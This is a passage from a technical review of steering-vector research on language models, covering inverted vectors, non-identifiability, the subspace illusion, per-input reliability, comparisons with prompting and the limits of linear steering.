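The second head detects the concept perfectly, but adding 1 to it lowers the result by 1, because the later layer subtracts it to correct the first head's overshoot. This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem, which guarantees the direction of the effect only when the difference in means covers every input to a linear predictor. Here the full vector is (2, 2), and adding it raises the result by 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, as intended. Steering the second head alone uses only part of that vector. The inverted vectors in the study also belong to single heads, so they are weak evidence that a vector for a whole layer's residual stream would shift the result in the wrong direction.

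Torop and colleagues found that inverted vectors can often be identified by their effect on later heads that also detect the concept. At the end of the question, before the model wrote anything, steering a head with an ordinary vector usually moved these later heads towards the concept's presence, while steering with an inverted vector usually moved them towards its absence. The sign of the average movement correctly classified 81% of the 90 vectors as ordinary or inverted. The researchers treat this as a diagnostic and don't claim that it explains the inversion.

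They then used this sign to improve inference-time intervention, which normally pushes all the selected heads towards the side that detection associates with the concept. Their version reverses the push for heads with a negative score. In the truthfulness tests on Gemma, a language model rated the free-form answers as follows.

| Method | Trying to raise truthfulness | Trying to lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
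| No steering | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary intervention | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| With reversed signs where needed | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The ordinary method made the model slightly more truthful when it was supposed to make it less truthful. Across three models, five concepts and both directions of steering, the correction helped in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. These experiments are stronger evidence that inversion matters than the 45 selected vectors, because the method chose heads by how well they detected the concept, regardless of whether they were inverted.

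### Can many vectors produce the same behaviour?

Even when a vector changes behaviour in the intended way, it may not be the direction the model uses to represent the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that infinitely many vectors can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show what any one of them represents.

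For a small step, the effect of adding αv to an activation is approximately

new output ≈ old output + α J(x) v

Here J(x), called the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each of the model's output scores changes with each number in the activation for prompt x. Now suppose the outputs ignore some vector v₀, so that J(x)v₀ = 0. Then

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. In the tiny network, J is (0, 1, 2). Adding (0, 1, 0) raises the output by 1, and so does adding (5, 1, 0), although the two vectors point in very different directions. No measurement of the output could tell them apart.

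The algebra is correct, but real models may not have such a v₀, because J(x) differs from prompt to prompt and v₀ has to satisfy the equation for all of them. If J is (0, 1, 2) for one prompt and (1, 0, 0) for another, adding (5, 1, 0) has the same effect as adding (0, 1, 0) on the first prompt but a different effect on the second. A language model also has far more output scores than numbers in an activation, so there need not be any direction that has no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions have almost no effect.

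Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a difference-in-means vector v for each of five traits, including formality and politeness. They compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. Classifiers rated the resulting texts, and the researchers measured the gap between the two average ratings in standard deviations, counting anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors, the gap averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

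However, each random vector had length 1. If v has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns it by less than 6 degrees. Two nearly identical vectors should have nearly identical effects, whether or not the model ignores any directions.

A fairer test in the same paper used random vectors of the same length as v and measured how far the model's output scores moved. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the scores by 43.7, and adding the random vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113.1 and 118.2. Across the five traits, the random vector's effect was 85% to 105% as large as the steering vector's in Qwen and 54% to 84% as large in Llama, so these directions clearly affect the models' output.

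Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because they use a different comparison. In Qwen, adding a random vector to v changes the output 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But geometry alone predicts about that ratio. Adding a vector of the same length at right angles to v moves the activation by the length of v, while replacing v with a vector nearly at right angles moves it by about √2 times that length. If every direction affected the output equally, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. Llama's ratios are lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, which does suggest that it responds less to some directions than to others.

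They also estimated how many directions matter by recording activations for 200 prompts. Llama's activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of their 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would have shown no variation in any model. A direction along which activations rarely vary can also still affect the output, like the third number in the tiny network. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that don't affect the output.

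Another of their experiments compared the difference in means with a vector from PCA. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, meaning they pointed in largely opposite directions, but the ratings of the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This small difference fits their view, but it would also occur if neither vector changed sentiment much at the strength they used. In a test on different kinds of prompt, the gap between v and v plus a random vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above their limit for equivalence.

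The experiments are therefore weak evidence that large parts of a model's activations have no effect on its output. The general warning still holds, because a successful steering test doesn't show which vector the model uses. A formality classifier gives each text a single score, and many vectors could raise that score equally while changing other things about the text. More detailed measurements, such as next-word probabilities on many prompts, would rule out more of these vectors.

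Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour as intended, and write that "the limitation is representational, not functional". A developer who only wants politer replies can use a vector without knowing whether it is the model's own representation of politeness, but an auditor using it to find out why a model was polite needs to know that.

### The subspace illusion

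Researchers often try to answer the auditor's question by swapping the component along one direction between two runs, as Fabien did with gender. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this test can succeed for the wrong reason.

In the tiny network, take the direction (1, 0, 1), which combines the number that the output ignores with the number that is always zero. An unpleasant scenario gives the activation (−1, −1, 0) and the output −1. A pleasant one gives (1, 1, 0) and the output 1. Swapping the component along (1, 0, 1) from the pleasant run into the unpleasant one adds (1, 0, 1) to the activation:

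(−1, −1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) = (0, −1, 1)

The output is now −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, the same as for a pleasant scenario. The direction also detects pleasantness perfectly, because the first number is x. It passes both tests, but the network computes its answer from the second number, which the swap did not change.

Swapping only the first number would do nothing, because the output doesn't depend on it. Swapping only the third would also do nothing, because it is zero in both runs. The combination works because the first number supplies the information and the third supplies an unused route to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They found examples in language models on two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and recalling facts. They also gave a case where the method succeeded, in which earlier work on the model's circuit had shown where to look.

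In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the label "illusion". They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

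The reply is a good reason not to dismiss a direction merely because part of it doesn't affect the output. A model can store a concept in more places than it reads it from, and a useful vector may cover all of them. But the reply doesn't solve the problem in the tiny network, where a successful swap doesn't show how the network normally reaches its answer. To establish that, a researcher also needs to show that the part of the direction that affects the output varies with the concept in ordinary runs.

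The difference in means partly avoids this problem. In the tiny network it is (2, 2, 0), where the third entry is zero because the unused third number has the same average in both groups. A direction trained to make swaps succeed lacks this protection, since training rewards any way of changing the output. Even with the difference in means, strong steering in a real network can push activations far outside their normal range, where later layers may respond differently than they do on ordinary text.

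### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that represent it

Opposites make a good test of whether a model's general representation of a concept also drives its behaviour. A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" has to infer that it should give the opposite. The same task can appear in English, in French or as a multiple-choice question. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in seven such tasks in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models.

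They chose heads in two ways. To find heads that drive the answer, they corrupted the examples in a prompt so that the task was no longer clear, then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts. The heads that most raised the probability of the right answer scored highest, and the sum of their outputs is called a *function vector*. To find heads that represent the task, they compared each head's outputs across 1,050 prompts and gave high scores to heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same task, regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector, although it isn't a difference between two groups.

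The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, and their top 20 had at most four in common. Function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The vectors were much more alike within a format than across formats, so they contained a lot of information about the format.

Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts that mixed three examples of opposites with two English-to-French translations. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens rose most in probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for opposites computed from each format.

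| Source of the vector | Function vector | Format-independent vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

For "salty", the function vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words such as "sucré" and "doux", and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model open a bracket, as if to name an option. The format-independent vector favoured the English opposite in every case. More broadly, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched but often lost it when they didn't, while format-independent vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

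The heads that best represent a task across formats can steer the model, even though the test for causal heads mostly missed them. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model's abstract representation of a task differs from the mechanism that drives its answers. They also moved activations between formats, such as from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, and found the same function-vector heads, which makes it less likely that the separation comes from testing each format on its own. But they inserted only one head's output at a time. If several format-independent heads carry the same information, inserting one may have little effect even though the model uses the group. Inserting groups of these heads together would better test whether the model normally relies on them.

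## How reliably does adding a concept vector change behaviour?

Adding a concept vector can change a model's behaviour as intended on average but shift it the wrong way on many individual inputs. Panickssery and colleagues reported probabilities averaged over 50 questions, and these averages don't show on how many questions the vector had the intended effect. Researchers who later measured each input separately found that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect.

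### Measuring each input

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test. They used contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, which is its token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities, and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They did this at seven multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of that line *steerability*.

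Suppose the logit difference is −2 when the researcher subtracts the vector, 0 without steering and 2 when the researcher adds it. The steerability, which is the slope across these three points, is 2. Adding the vector raises the probability of the intended answer from 50% to 88%, counting only the two answers. Tan and colleagues call an input anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning that adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely.

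Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and in several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The answer format caused some of this variation. For example, a vector might raise the logit difference by 1 because of the behaviour, but also favour the answer "A" by 1.5. The logit difference then rises by 2.5 on questions where "A" shows the behaviour and falls by 0.5 on questions where "B" shows it. If half the questions are of each kind, the average change is 1, even though the vector reduces the logit difference on half of them. This would produce two clusters of inputs, which Tan and colleagues often saw in datasets that were hard to steer.

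The answer letters were balanced when the vectors were computed, so their effect should have cancelled out. The model was still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. In some datasets the format explained much of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

They also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a practical problem, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

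### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun studied why steering is unreliable, using 36 behaviour datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. He computed each vector from 250 contrasting pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering lowered the logit difference, the opposite of the intended effect, on about a third of all questions and on 3% to 50% of those in individual datasets. Two measurements of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work reliably on.

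One is how well the differences within individual pairs agree with their average, measured by the mean cosine between them. Compare two behaviours with two pairs each:

| | First difference | Second difference | Average | Mean cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy behaviour | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (4, 0) | 0.80 |
| Hard behaviour | (1.4, 4.8) | (1.4, −4.8) | (1.4, 0) | 0.28 |

All four differences have length 5. For the easy behaviour, the average retains most of each pair's difference. For the hard behaviour, it retains very little, because the differences point in mostly opposite directions and cancel when averaged.

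Braun's other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the difference in means. Suppose the two averages are 4 apart and each group follows a bell curve. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, the averages are 4 standard deviations apart, and adding the vector puts about 98% of the negative examples past the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 4, the averages are only 1 standard deviation apart. Adding the vector then raises the share of negative examples past the midpoint from 31% to 69%, which leaves 31% on the negative side.

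Braun attributes the unreliability to inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent size. If size were the problem, the differences in hard datasets would vary more in length, and any single strength would push some inputs too far and others not far enough. But the lengths had a similar relative spread in easy and hard datasets. What differed was how much the pairs cancelled. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector, while in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. (In the table, the ratios are 1.25 and 3.6.)

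The evidence for this is good but correlational, and it comes from one model. Cancellation also shortens the vector, so adding the same multiple of it changes the activations less, which could explain some of the smaller average effects. Neither predictor fully explains why steering backfires. The vector moves every activation the same distance in the same direction, so if the behaviour depended linearly on the activations, every input would respond equally. Since responses differ, the later layers must process the same change differently in different contexts.

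Changing the training prompts did not make steering reliable. Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines between them from 0.07 to 0.86, but they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering shifted behaviour the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

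### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested longer answers from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, rather than the single token measured with multiple-choice questions. For each model and layer, they sampled 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and gave each method 144 training examples per concept. The steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction and include the concept in its answer.

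A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent answer still gets 0 overall if it ignores either the bridge or the instruction.

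| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 is a vector that Wu and colleagues trained both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present.

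The difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied among the best methods for detecting concepts. The difference in means was far worse than a prompt at steering the model, and the probe was nearly useless for it.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The steering comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the difference in means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, so the vector also contains the difference between the two models' writing styles. A contrast set without this confound might have given a better vector, but the confound seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.239 and 0.894.

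### Have trained vectors closed the gap?

They have, but only when researchers steer at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what a prompt does to a model's activations. It changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation h:

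new h = h + α max(0, w · h + b) z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and training sets w, b and z. If w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the method adds 3αz to an activation of (5, 1) and nothing to an activation of (1, 4). In the most successful version, training makes the steered activations match those of a model given the prompt.

The table gives AxBench scores for concepts from layer 20 of each model.

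| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best trained fixed vector, one layer | 0.606 | 0.903 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Training accounts for most of the improvement over the difference in means, but a single trained vector still scores below a prompt. The method that varies the steering strength beats prompting by 0.140 in the smaller model and by only 0.045 in the larger one. In the smaller model, its answers were also noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Both models date from 2024, and prompting improved more with model size than steering did, so the advantage may not hold for current models.

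Steering is clearly weaker than prompting at getting a model to follow formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted, compared with 71.9% under the best steering method. Combining the prompt with a trained vector added at one layer raised compliance to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, but the combination made some other models' text less coherent.

Sparse autoencoders may also be better than AxBench suggested. Wu and colleagues attributed some of the autoencoders' low scores to poor feature labels, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

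### Too little or too much

Adding too little of the vector hardly changes the answer, but too much makes the model stop following the instruction and eventually write nonsense. In AxBench, every increase in strength lowered the instruction score for every method. In the earlier layers, the score for including the concept rose at first, then fell when steering became very strong.

A steering score is hard to interpret without a measure of the text's coherence, because stronger steering can bring out a trait while making the text less coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this trade-off for three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted the steering strength until the text reached a chosen level of coherence, then scored how clearly it showed the trait. For Llama 3.2 3B, steering with the difference in means scored 46.1 at a coherence of 80 out of 100. When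 the text had to be as coherent as a prompted model's, the score fell to 28.9, while prompting scored 91.5.

The choice of strength can also inflate a result. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* tests strengths ranging from the first that visibly changes the output to those that make it incomplete or incoherent, and keeps the best score for each question. This shows that a good strength exists for each question, but a user who has to fix the strength in advance would probably get worse results.

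### How far does "more vector, more concept" hold?

People often think of steering as linear, so that twice the vector has twice the effect. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, tests how far this holds. It approximates the change in the model's prediction loss when someone adds α times a vector as

change ≈ gα + ½κα² + ⅙tα³

where g is the slope of the loss along the vector, κ is its curvature, and t is how fast the curvature changes. The linear description holds while the last two terms are small next to the first. If g = 1, κ = 4 and t = 0, the change is α + 2α². The second term stays below half of the first only while α is less than 0.25. At α = 1 it is twice as large as the first, and the total change is 3 instead of the 1 that the slope predicts.

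The post reports tests of this on eight small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding directions. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the linear description failed at α = 1 on 52% to 100% of inputs, with a median of 92%. A summary covering all eight models gives a median of 89.2%. The formula's predicted limits correlated with the measured limits at 0.49 to 0.80.

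These high failure rates mean that a researcher can't use a small test to predict what a larger push will do. Steering didn't necessarily fail on 92% of inputs. In the example above, the vector moved the loss in the predicted direction, but three times as far as predicted.

Staying inside the linear range isn't always best either. In a task that uses steering to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, the standard strength worked despite being 3.1 to 53.7 times the predicted limit. Keeping the strength within the limit removed less of the dangerous knowledge and did more damage to the model's general ability. The formula did better at steering personality traits. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, it beat the strongest fixed strength on both effect and coherence in 37 of 45 cases, but with a smaller model as judge the count fell to 21.

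Another approach changes the vector instead of the strength. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes the vector's components along the directions in which the loss curves most. This lowers the theoretical limit on curvature along the vector by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. The paper reports better text at high strengths.

### Why the same vector affects inputs differently

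Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. Each input has an ideal shift, which they call the axis, that would take its activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A steering vector computed from many inputs will differ slightly from the axis, and they hypothesise that the direction of this difference matters as well as its size.

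Suppose the ideal shift for an input is (4, 0), the sum of (3, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept that has to change with it. The steering vectors (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5) are both about 7 degrees from the ideal shift, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the other concept. Gao and colleagues predict that the first will bring out the target concept easily, while the second will delay or suppress it.

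With more dimensions, a vector can point away from the axis in any direction around it, so the space around the axis can be pictured as a cylinder. Vectors in some sectors of the cylinder help the concept, while those in others hinder it. Each input has its own axis and sectors, so the same vector can fall in a helpful sector for one input and an unhelpful one for another.

They also argue that the ideal shift alone doesn't determine the helpful sector. The same (4, 0) could be the sum of (3, −1) from the target and (1, 1) from the other concept, in which case (4, −0.5) would be the better vector. Someone who knows the axis can therefore calculate how far a vector is from it, but not whether that deviation will help.

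Experiments on 100 concepts and several models fit the predicted pattern. Part of the account is true by definition, since any vector splits into a part along an axis and a part at right angles to it. The substantive claim is that the sector determines the outcome. Even if that is right, the argument shows only that the sector can't be identified from the ideal shift. Other measurements of the input might identify it.

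The cylindrical hypothesis is also an alternative to Braun's explanation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which the separation between groups did not consistently predict how well steering worked. If the cylindrical hypothesis is right, steering will work badly on some inputs even for a behaviour with well-separated groups.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped the negative activations into clusters and computed a vector for each. The directions of these vectors were very different from that of the overall vector, so at least some of the variation between inputs follows a pattern that a method could exploit.

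### What helps, and what it costs

One remedy is to search more widely for a good layer and strength. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful vector often exists even when steering seems to fail, and that researchers miss it because they use the same layer for every concept. Their search tries up to 50 combinations of layer and strength per concept. Each trial takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write a set of answers and a second model has to judge them.

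One way to save trials is to measure how well the activation differences between contrasting prompts agree at each layer, using the last token of each prompt. This requires no steering. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average.

But search doesn't work for every concept. When the direction changed more from one question to the next, the search took longer (r = 0.44) and the best result it found was worse (r = −0.46). The second correlation supports Braun's view that some behaviours are poorly suited to a single vector, though it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best results.

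The best layer also depends on the test. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the difference in means works only in late layers for some concepts, although many earlier experiments favoured the middle layers. Its explanation is that a vector raises a word's probability when it lines up with that word's unembedding, and in earlier layers a concept can be present without lining up with the unembedding. This explanation fits tests that look for particular words better than tests of a broad trait such as honesty. The paper also divides the gain in the target's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, so side effects lower a vector's score.

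Vectors that depend on the input avoid applying the same average to every input, but they need extra computation or training. Representation engineering's contrast vectors need two extra runs of the model for each input. Heyman and Vandeputte's method adds little computation during use, but it first requires collecting successful examples of the behaviour and training a separate set of vectors for each concept. For personality traits, those examples came from prompting the same model, so the method can't easily produce a trait that no prompt brings out.

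Bao and colleagues reduce two other problems by training the strength together with the direction and adding the vector only at a few tokens of the prompt. They don't have to search for a strength for each new vector, but they must still tune the training settings once for each layer of each model. Attention carries the effect to later tokens, and the model writes its answer without further intervention. On AxBench, this method did better than adding a vector at every token when both were trained the same way. It also gave a better balance between keeping the model's general abilities and resisting prompts that try to suppress the concept. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the effect could last through contexts of about 1,000 tokens, which is short compared with many real conversations.
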